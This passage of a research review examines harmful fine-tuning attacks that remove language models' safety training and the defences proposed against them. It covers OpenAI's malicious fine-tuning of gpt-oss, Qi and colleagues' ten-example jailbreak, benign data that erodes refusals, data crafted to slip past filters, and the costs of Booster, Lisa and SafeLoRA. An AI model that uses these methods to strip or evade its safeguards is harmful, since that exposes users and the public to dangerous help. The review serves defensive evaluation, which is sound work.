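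The argument that criminals have other options does not apply to careless customers or their users. If a company's support assistant has lost its safety training, the company and its users are at risk whether or not criminals have those options.

The remaining assumption is that fine-tuning only makes a model more willing to answer. This holds when the model refuses a question it could have answered. If it doesn't know the answer, someone has to add the capability, which takes suitable data and may not succeed. The harmfulness scores in most fine-tuning papers can't separate these effects, because the judge marks whether an answer is harmful but doesn't check whether it would work.

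### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to measure both effects. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, these OpenAI researchers used the company's own reinforcement learning system to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a far stronger attacker than a customer with 1,000 examples. This attacker was technically expert, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

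They first trained the model until it almost never refused unsafe prompts, while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it on specialised data and to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model from 2025, and of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open-weight models of the time.

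The biology results were these:

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts, having scored 0% before because it refused | Within noise of all three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | One point above o3 | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
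| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Set by 12 PhD biologists | Below the experts and o3 | Significantly better, even before the fine-tuning |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The long-answer test shows how restoring a model's willingness to answer can raise its score. The released model scored zero because it refused, and the fine-tuned model outscored the experts. The three other open models could already give answers of about the same quality, so the jump is less alarming than it looks. The protocol test comes closer to measuring capability, and the model scored below the experts on it even after training on data made for the purpose.

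Cybersecurity tests separate added skill from restored willingness more cleanly, because the original gpt-oss never refused those tasks. Training raised its score on professional exercises slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. Retrying helped, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on somebody else's live system probably couldn't.

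Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

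The comparison probably makes the added risk of gpt-oss look a little larger than it was. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so they understated what a determined attacker could get from them. But they may not have reached the worst case for gpt-oss itself. They acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and further pre-training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more.

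### What the reviewers and the study left open

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight and one more partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out more capability, but only two of the six for additional tests.

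The partly addressed item was METR's urgent request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not share them. Readers can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how close it came to those thresholds. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says that its conclusions did not change.

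METR also points out that the study's threat model doesn't cover the case where somebody adds a capability in good faith. A biology start-up with far more resources could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the result. A malicious user could then start from a more capable model without paying for the improvement.

"Worst-case" is also a strong term for any study of this kind. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it is still unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model might do after realistic tampering. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous shows what one team achieved with the time and data it had. This team had OpenAI's training system, so its failure is better evidence than most, but it doesn't rule out that others could get further.

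A deeper problem with judging releases by added risk is that small increases accumulate. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on some dangerous task, every release looks marginal, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that publishers also consider absolute risk. Their reassurance also depends on the date. OpenAI was already treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones by months, a finding about gpt-oss from August 2025 is weak evidence about the open models that people can download and fine-tune in late 2026.

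## What data the attacker and the defender are assumed to have

In a typical experiment, the customer uploads 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) both use this harmful ratio of 0.1 as their standard setting. The defender usually has data too, often including harmful examples much like the attacker's. Critics doubt that real uploads contain so much harmful material, expect a filter to catch any harmful examples they do contain, and suspect that the defender's data makes defence too easy.

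### How much of an upload would be harmful

A ratio of 0.1 looks high for a careless customer. A company's message archive may contain many abusive messages from its customers, but 100 harmful questions with harmful answers would mean that its staff had given harmful help 100 times.

A ratio of 0.1 looks low for a deliberate attacker. Someone who only wants to break the model has no use for film reviews or maths problems and could upload only harmful pairs. They would add ordinary examples only to look less suspicious or to get a model that also performs a useful task. The ratio is therefore a compromise that describes neither person well. Researchers can avoid defending it by reporting results for a range of ratios, from entirely harmless to entirely harmful data.

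Even then, the ratio is hard to interpret. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a higher ratio made Llama2-7B worse at maths, which the researchers attribute mainly to keeping the total number of examples fixed, so that each harmful example they added replaced a maths problem. The size of the upload can also matter far more than it did in the *Vaccine* experiment. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), an undefended model's harmful score was 16.2 after training on 1,000 examples, 38.7 after 1,500, 55.7 after 2,000 and 63.2 after 2,500, so a defence tested only at 1,000 examples would have faced the weakest of these attacks.

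### The demonstrations of 2023

The best-known evidence that a few examples are enough comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They took their harmful examples from a public collection of attempts to provoke a model and checked by hand that each one was harmful. They put 330 different harmful requests to each model, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5, before and after fine-tuning.

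| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8 → 87.0 | 0.3 → 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting values differ because the researchers used a different system prompt (standing instructions to the model) with each data set.

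Training on ten examples through OpenAI cost less than $0.20. For Llama, five passes through ten examples, in batches of ten, updated the model's parameters five times. OpenAI's check on training data flagged none of the harmful examples at the time, although the company has since tightened its screening.

These results seem to conflict with *Vaccine*, in which ten harmful examples moved the safety-trained model's score by only 1.2 points, but the two experiments used very different datasets. Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone (p = 1), whereas *Vaccine* mixed its ten with 990 film reviews (p = 0.01). The models, judges and starting scores also differed, so dilution may not explain the whole gap. A paper that cites Qi and colleagues' ten-example result to justify an experiment at p = 0.01 is relying on evidence from a very different upload.

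### What harmless data does

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, which people use to make models more helpful. After one pass of fine-tuning on either, both models gave more harmful answers. Huang and colleagues disputed this finding on the basis of their film-review runs. The damage from Alpaca and Dolly was much smaller than from harmful examples, and it depended on the settings. With Llama, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it worse, but more passes did not always do so.

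Newer models show the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained three models for one pass over Dolly and scored their answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.300, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 0.204 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 0.224. All three scores were substantially higher than before training, and the largest model was no safer than the 14-billion-parameter one.

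In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained models from different families that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is the worst case across their models, data sets and kinds of safety training, so an ordinary customer should not expect a result like it.

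Guo and colleagues also trained models on the examples whose gradients (the directions in which training pushes the parameters) conflict most with safety, on those that conflict least, and on a random selection. Safety collapsed to a comparable degree each time. This is evidence against the explanation of earlier researchers, who had blamed a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients. If those were the main cause, training on examples with little conflict should not have harmed safety.

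They propose that the model still recognises a harmful request but stops turning that recognition into a refusal. To locate the change, they measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in each block of parameters. For each block they calculated

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of the wanted answer to question i. The largest eigenvalue of F is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the final layer it rose 11.2-fold for refusals after the harmless training, but only about 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The model's internal signal for refusing also survived, while a stronger signal for complying overrode it. When the researchers copied internal activations between the models from before and after the training, the final layer had the most influence over whether the model refused. That is better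 evidence of cause than the sensitivity figures alone.

The size of the damage is less certain than its existence. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. This may partly explain why Qi and colleagues disagree with Huang and colleagues about harmless data, and it makes a single run weak evidence for either side.

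These results make the argument about ratios less important when the customer is careless. A company can weaken its model's safety training with data that contains no harmful examples, so p = 0 is a realistic test and probably the most common real case.

### Would a filter solve the problem?

The filter objection holds that a provider sees every example before training, that harmful examples are recognisable, and that a classifier can remove them cheaply. If so, experiments that train on unfiltered harmful examples describe a service that no competent provider would operate.

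Huang and colleagues reply that filters make mistakes. They tested the moderation model released with BeaverTails and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. For an upload of 1,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, those rates give:

| Examples | In the upload | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Harmless | 900 | 33 | 867 |

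The harmful ratio after filtering is

p′ = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

where m is the share of harmful items the filter misses and e is the share of harmless items it wrongly removes. Here p′ is about 0.009, down from 0.1.

The arithmetic doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that simple detection is not sufficient. In their *Vaccine* experiment, ten harmful examples in 1,000 made no clear difference to the safety-trained model. By that measure, eight in 875 would be close to harmless, so this filter, though imperfect, would have stopped nearly all of the attack. To show that the filter fails, they would have to train a model on the data it lets through and measure the harmful score.

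The false alarms may be a bigger practical problem than the misses. If only ten of the 1,000 examples were harmful, the filter would remove about nine of them along with 36 harmless ones, so four in five of the removed examples would be harmless. An entirely clean upload would also lose about 36 examples. A provider that rejected every file containing a flagged example would therefore turn away almost all of its honest customers, so it would have to drop the flagged examples or set a threshold for rejection. Losing 4% of the data would rarely ruin a customer's model, but the errors may not be spread evenly. A poison-control centre or a computer-security firm could lose far more of its data, and the lost examples would be the ones it most needs.

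The calculation also treats all harmful examples as equally easy to miss and equally damaging. The eight that get through may be borderline cases that do little harm, or they may be the most carefully written ones. With a larger upload of 10,000 examples in the same proportions, p′ would be the same, but about 77 harmful ones would get through.

The 7.71% error rate comes from one early classifier and shouldn't be taken as the rate for the filters that providers use now. Huang and colleagues don't state what data they tested the classifier on. If the test items came from BeaverTails, they resembled its training data, and it would probably do worse on customers' files.

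Error rates also vary enormously between tools. Qi and colleagues ran several on the 100 harmful examples from their attack:

| Tool, as of 2023 | Harmful questions flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

Their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. The share of harmful examples missed on the same data therefore ranged from zero to more than 80%, depending on the tool. The first three tools are now only of historical interest, and the GPT-4 result suggests that even in 2023 a provider willing to pay for a stronger model could have caught the plain attack. To judge a current service, one would need to know its filter's error rates on the kind of data its customers upload.

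*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* handles the objection better than a calculation can. Its defence filters out harmful prompts with a "teacher" model trained to refuse them, so for a fair comparison the competing defences were given a filter too, based on Llama Guard 3, a newer classifier from Meta. The paper's defence therefore can't look better merely because the others had no filter, although one filter may be more accurate than the other. Adding an undefended model trained on filtered data would show whether a provider with a filter needs a further defence.

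Better classifiers may not be enough, however, against an attacker who designs data to pass a filter. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time has fundamental limits, and they recommend research on defences that check many examples together.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) says that toxicity detectors can screen out openly harmful data but entirely miss harmless examples that damage safety. The detectors are working correctly when they let these examples through, because the content is harmless. A filter that caught them would have to predict how each example will affect the model, whatever its content looks like.

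*DataShield* (2026) attempts to build such a filter. It scores harmless examples by how far training on them would shift the model's internal representations towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the original models on several tests, whereas training on randomly chosen examples often broke the safeguards.

This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that every selection of harmless examples did comparable damage. But the two groups ranked examples by different measures, so they could both be right if conflict between gradients predicts risk poorly and a shift towards compliance predicts it better. Even if the *DataShield* result holds up, a customer can't always do without the examples that score badly. A filter that keeps the safest 1,000 examples is useful to a customer with many interchangeable examples, but less useful to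 one whose task depends on the examples it removes.

The filter objection is therefore strong against papers that claim a current service is exposed to openly harmful uploads, unless their experiments include a filter. It is weak against research on harmless data, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their users wouldn't filter their own data.

### The three data sets a defender may need

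Huang and colleagues list three kinds of data that researchers assume a defender has:

| Data set | Question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Harmful | Safe | Teach or restore refusals |
| Harmful examples | Harmful | Harmful | Show the defence what an attack looks like |
| Ordinary examples ("proxy" data) | Harmless | Helpful | Keep the model useful |

Vaccine needs only safety examples. RepNoise also needs harmful ones, and TAR uses harmful and ordinary examples. Some peer reviewers have objected even to requiring safety examples, but that objection is weak because a provider that trained its model to refuse must have had such examples. A company that hosts somebody else's model may not have the publisher's safety data, but it can use public collections.

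The defender also needs only a modest amount of safety data, although estimates vary widely. When Qi and colleagues added ten safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the top harmfulness score fell from 91.8% to 72.1%. It fell to 26.4% with 50 safety examples and 23.0% with 100, still far above the original 1.8%. When the training data was Alpaca, 250 safety examples reduced the share from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* gives the defender as many safety examples as the customer has training examples. *Unforgotten Safety* cites earlier work in which adding up to 5% of safety data was enough, while larger shares made models refuse harmless requests.

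At the other extreme, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports repairing damaged models with a single safety example. After the repair, the Llama models complied with none of the harmful test requests, and the Mistral and Qwen models returned close to their original behaviour. The number of harmful examples in the earlier training made no difference.

Guo and colleagues' account makes the one-example repair more plausible than it first seems. If the model still recognises harmful requests and has only stopped refusing them, the repair has little to teach it. Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with a few safety examples, and supplying the opening words of a refusal cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without further training. The one-example repair also happens after the customer's training, whereas Qi and colleagues' safety examples had to compete with harmful ones during it. So the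 lower estimates don't necessarily contradict the higher ones.

The assumption about harmful examples matters more. Booster, an alignment-stage defence by the *Vaccine* group, shows why. It minimises

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

where f is the model's loss on safety examples, h is its loss on the defender's harmful examples, α is the size of a simulated training step and λ sets how much the second part counts. The term on the right is the loss on harmful examples after one step of simulated attack. The bracket therefore measures how much the model would learn from that step, and the defence trains the model to learn as little as possible.

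The simulated attack moves in the direction ∇h, which is computed entirely from the defender's harmful examples. This trains the model to resist real attackers whose data pushes the parameters in a similar direction, but the formula doesn't guarantee protection against data that pushes them elsewhere.

### When the defence and the attack share a source

In many papers the directions are bound to be similar because the data come from the same source. Of the 38 defences that Huang and colleagues tabulate, 16 use BeaverTails as a source of harmful data. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* takes its harmful questions from BeaverTails for preparing the defence, for the attack and for the final test. The objection is that this makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it was in effect prepared with advance knowledge of the attack.

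The usual reply is that the individual examples differ. Huang and colleagues specify that the defender's harmful examples should be separate from those used in the attack, and *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* kept the three sets distinct. This rules out the crudest form of cheating, in which a defence memorises the attack's exact examples.

Testing a defence on a second sample from the same collection doesn't answer the objection, because the two samples share topics, question style, typical answer length and the labellers' idea of what counts as harmful. Success on the second sample shows that the defence generalises to new examples of the same kind, but a provider needs it to work on whatever somebody uploads. This is already a concern, since small changes in the type of harm could make RepNoise fail.

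Still, the assumption is partly reasonable. BeaverTails is public, and an unsophisticated attacker might well download it. A provider also knows which uses its policies forbid and can collect examples of each, so it is reasonable to let the defence prepare for those categories. It is less reasonable to assume that the attacker's examples will be written like those in the defender's data set.

An experiment could settle the matter for any particular defence. Researchers would prepare it with harmful examples from one collection, then attack it once with new examples from that collection and once with examples from another. For each attack source s they would calculate

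protection(s) = harmful score without the defence − harmful score with it

The undefended model is essential because the second collection might make for a weaker attack, and a defended model could then get a low harmful score even if the defence did nothing. The original result depended on the overlap if protection shrinks sharply with the second collection, but not if it is about the same with both.

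Some recent papers partly address the overlap between the defender's and the attacker's data. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its harmful test requests from four collections: 1,177 from BeaverTails, 983 from AdvBench, 200 from JailbreakBench and 100 from HarmBench. This guards against a defence that works on only one style of question, but it doesn't vary the data that the attacker trains on. *Jailbreak to Protect* comes closer. It separates the provider's data from the customer's, which it calls a cross-dataset setting, and takes the customer's harmful examples from BeaverTails. A defence can't succeed in this setting just because it was prepared on the attacker's collection. Repeating the experiment with provider data from BeaverTails would show how much the usual overlap helps a defence.

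The same comparison works for categories of harm. Researchers could leave fraud out of the defender's examples, for instance, and then attack using only examples of fraud. They would need to repeat this with several categories, because safety training doesn't protect all of them equally. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others. If researchers tested only fraud and the defence failed, the reason might be that the model's safeguards against fraud were fragile from the start.

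## What a defence costs, and the choice of model, task and judge

A provider could repeat the original safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. In the survey, Huang and colleagues rule this out because safety data sets are typically large, so repeating the training for every customer would take too much computing power. It might also undo some of the customer's fine-tuning. Most defences try to provide similar protection with smaller drawbacks. Critics who call them impractical say they still take too much computing time, reduce accuracy too much or make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

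Many researchers save money by using small adaptors, easy tasks and free judges. These choices limit what an experiment can prove, and they don't make a defence any cheaper for a provider.

### Paying once or paying on every job

Booster is an alignment-stage defence, so the provider pays for it before any customer arrives. At each step of the safety training, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, reduce what the model would learn from a simulated attack, using the update

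w_new = w − η [ ∇f(w) + λ ( ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) ) ]

where w′ = w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖ is the model after the simulated attack. As before, f and h are the losses on safety examples and harmful examples, α is the size of the simulated step and λ is the weight given to the protection. The learning rate is η. An exact version would also need second derivatives, which are very expensive to compute, so the researchers treat that part as constant.

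The update contains three gradients, and each requires a pass forwards and backwards through the model. Ordinary safety training needs only ∇f(w). The researchers measured what this and other defences added:

| Method | Safety training (hours) | One customer's job (hours) | Memory for safety training (GB) | Memory for the job (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.54 | 0.10 | 49.33 | 40.01 |
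| Vaccine | 1.06 | 0.10 | 50.52 | 40.01 |
| Booster | 1.86 | 0.10 | 57.86 | 40.01 |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 0.10 | 72.47 | 40.01 |
| Lisa | 0.54 | 0.10 | 49.33 | 45.35 |

Lisa is a fine-tuning-stage defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, so it adds computation to every job. On these figures, repeating the ordinary safety training after each job would raise the time per job from 0.10 hours to 0.64, which supports the survey's reason for rejecting that approach. The one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot* would avoid most of that extra time if it proves reliable.

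Suppose that a one-time defence adds E hours to the safety training and a recurring defence adds c hours to each job. After N jobs they have cost E and Nc, so they break even at

N* = E / c

For Booster, E is 1.86 − 0.54 = 1.32 hours. Compared with a defence that doubles the length of each job, c is 0.10 hours and N* is 13.2, so Booster takes less total time from the 14th job. Compared with one that makes each job a tenth longer, Booster breaks even at 132 jobs.

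In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues argue that a one-time overhead is easy to accept because one safety-trained model can serve millions of fine-tuning requests. That is fair, but their measurements show that a recurring overhead can also be tiny. Lisa's jobs took the same number of hours as undefended ones to two decimal places, so it added less than 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, per job. Lisa would have to run more than 132 jobs before its total added time matched Booster's. Lisa also uses 5.34 GB more memory per job, but an 80 GB graphics card has room for that, so it costs the provider nothing extra unless several jobs share a card.

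The break-even point also depends on the scale of the safety training. If ordinary safety training takes T hours and the defence multiplies that by k, while a recurring defence adds a fraction r to a job of t hours, then

N* = (k − 1)T / (rt)

In the experiment, T was only 5.4 times t. If a commercial developer's safety training took 1,000 times as long and its customers' jobs stayed the same length, the 13.2 jobs would become 13,200. A large provider might run that many, but a platform that offers a dozen base models would have to run that many on each one, and start again whenever it replaced a model.

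Finding settings that work can take longer than running the defence itself. Booster's harmful score was 8.3 with α at 0.1 but 72.4 with α at 0.5. Raising λ from 20 to 100 took the score from 5.2 to 77.2, far worse than having no defence. The paper reports 13 combinations of the two settings, which would take about 24 hours to run at 1.86 hours each. With that time included, Booster would need 237 fine-tuning jobs, instead of 14, before it took less total time than a defence that doubles the length of each job. Defences that run with every job need tuning too, but each trial is much shorter. Harmful data is a smaller burden, since Booster worked with 50 examples, although it failed with 20.

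Commercial providers evidently accept some recurring overhead. Fraser and colleagues reproduced the log of a GPT-4o-mini fine-tuning job they ran through OpenAI's service in 2025. Training took about 42 minutes, and OpenAI's check of the finished model added another 13, or 31%. These are elapsed times, so they don't show how much computing power the check used. Still, some providers would probably tolerate a defence that makes each job 10% longer.

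### What the customer loses

A defence can also make the customer's model less accurate, which computing hours don't measure. In the Booster experiments, Lisa reduced the harmful score on GSM8K from 14.8 to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 15.2 to 12.0, a loss of about a fifth of the correct answers. Booster raised accuracy to 17.1 on the same task.

SafeLoRA, a post-fine-tuning defence, takes little computing because it needs no further training or data. It compares the weights of a model before and after its original safety training, and treats the difference as the directions that matter for safety. If a layer's LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested it on four models and compared two ways of choosing its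 settings. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Harmful score after maths | Science accuracy | Harmful score after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.46 | 6.93 | 74.07 | 3.62 |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.73 | 2.50 | 67.73 | 3.29 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.78 | 3.18 | 69.93 | 6.72 |

On the maths problems, going from the most accurate version to the safest one lowered the harmful score by 0.68 points and accuracy by 18 points. On the science questions, even the most accurate version was less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA. Yet with Qwen3-4B, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety on the maths problems. A small loss of accuracy on one model and one task therefore doesn't show that customers with other models or tasks would also lose little accuracy.

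A defence can also make a model refuse harmless requests:

wrongful refusal rate = 100 × (harmless requests refused) / (harmless requests)

Fine-tune accuracy reflects a model's refusal of harmless requests only when those requests are part of the customer's own task. In the Booster experiments, a model with ordinary safety training scored 81.5 on film reviews after training on clean data, compared with 92.9 for Booster. The researchers suspect that the first model had learned to refuse harmless questions. This is plausible because its accuracy rose to 91.7 when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, and those examples may have taught it to answer again.

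Researchers can test for wrongful refusals directly. The public test XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that use a violent word innocently. Wrongful refusals don't fit into the break-even formula because they grow with the number of requests, not the number of jobs. If a one-time defence raises the wrongful refusal rate by one percentage point, the model will refuse, on average, one more of every 100 harmless requests for as long as customers use it.

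### LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

In an appendix of personal opinions, the survey ranks training methods by how much interest their results will attract, with reinforcement learning from human feedback first, full supervised fine-tuning second and LoRA third. The higher-ranked methods also cost more. The survey's list of 38 defences shows what researchers chose. The counts below follow that list, except that they group Surgery with the defences that started from models with safety training, because Liu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models.

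| Stage of defence | LoRA only | LoRA and full | Full only | Reinforcement learning | Base model with safety training | Base model without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Post-fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 16 |

The survey doesn't specify the training method for one defence or the base model for another. More than half of the defences, including the group's own Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, used only LoRA, the lowest-ranked method.

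Huang and colleagues point out, however, that LoRA is light enough for a service with many customers, so a provider may well use it. A LoRA experiment can therefore be more realistic for testing claims about such a provider. It doesn't show whether the defence would hold when every parameter can change. This matters most for open-weight models, because the attacker chooses the fine-tuning method.

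A critic might also suspect that LoRA and memory-saving compression themselves cause the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in two harmless data sets and then training it on its own answers. It ended up much less harmful than a model trained the same way on the data sets' original answers. Content that is new to the model therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

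Supervised experiments of either kind provide little evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning, which providers now sell. Booster simulates an attack using harmful questions paired with harmful answers, but a customer who supplies a grader doesn't have to supply any answers. The survey already includes two attacks that use reinforcement learning, both from autumn 2025.

### Who did the safety training

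Starting with a model its maker has already safety-trained saves work and is closer to what providers sell. In the survey, Huang and colleagues warn that a defence may then succeed only because of some step in the maker's training that researchers don't know about. They recommend a base model without safety training for alignment-stage defences, because these are meant to be part of that training. The counts broadly match this advice, since eight of the 11 alignment-stage defences used such a base, while most of the fine-tuning-stage defences did not.

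Hidden steps can change a result. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before, while both of their open-weight models complied with more. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards, which benefits customers but prevented the researchers from isolating the effect of fine-tuning.

Home-made safety training has a different weakness, which is that its quality varies widely. After training on clean film reviews, Llama2-7B had a harmful score of 48.6 in the *Vaccine* experiment and 1.3 in the *Booster* experiment. Overlapping teams did the safety training and used the same kind of judge. For *Booster*, they used 5,000 safety examples from an expanded version of BeaverTails. The starting point also affects how good a defence looks. At p = 0.05, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 9.8 points in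 both papers, but this was 19% of the undefended score in *Vaccine* and 45% in *Booster*. An experiment on a home-made model does not show how much the defence would add to a commercial developer's safety training.

### An easy task or a general one

Film reviews are a convenient task because training is quick and every answer is right or wrong, but Booster's results show the danger of testing on them alone. With a tenth of the customer's data harmful, Booster reduced the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 when the rest was film reviews, but only from 40.7 to 36.7 when the rest came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Lisa reduced the score to 14.3 on the same AlpacaEval data. The AlpacaEval runs also made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so the task may not fully explain the difference. But a reader who saw only the film-review results would conclude that Booster was clearly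 the better defence, which could be wrong for a company building a general assistant.

Training on tasks with very short answers can also distort the safety measurement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Qwen3-8B's harmful score rose from 6.8 to 35.8 after training on multiple-choice science questions. *Vaccine* had reported the opposite error, with a different judge marking one-word answers as harmless. The same loss of ability can therefore make a model look dangerous or safe, depending on the judge.

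Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of the answers alongside their safety. They use perplexity, which is high when a separate language model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. They also recommend choosing training settings by accuracy on the customer's task, because a customer would normally deploy the version that does the task best. This is a good argument for using tasks with checkable answers, but not for relying on a single easy task.

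### A commercial judge or an open classifier

According to the survey, GPT-4 is the judge that safety researchers most readily accept, and it agrees well with human ratings, but many groups can't afford it. Qi and colleagues used it, as did SafeLoRA. Vaccine, Booster and Lisa, all from one group, used the free BeaverTails classifier, as did Liu and colleagues in 2026. One earlier defence paper searched the answers for set phrases, which takes even less computing. Scoring by a commercial judge also can't be repeated if the company withdraws the model.

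An imperfect judge doesn't automatically invalidate a comparison. Suppose that it flags a share s of harmful answers and a share u of harmless ones. The difference it measures between two models is then

measured difference = (s − u) × true difference

If s is larger than u and the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the judge understates the gap between the models but ranks them correctly. However, one model may produce far more incoherent answers than the other, which makes the error rates differ. Researchers who use a cheap judge therefore need people to check a sample of answers from both the defended and the undefended model.

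Judges may also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which detects harmful content, with the classifier supplied with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. That classifier measures whether the model complied. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can answer an unsafe request safely without refusing it. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, further training often lowered the harmfulness score while raising compliance.

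This may explain why two papers from the same Canadian laboratory seem to disagree. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance and found that it stayed high or rose with longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard and found that safety generally worsened in the first two passes and then recovered.

The choice of test prompts also affects the result. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, so a study using only one of these test sets could reach either conclusion.

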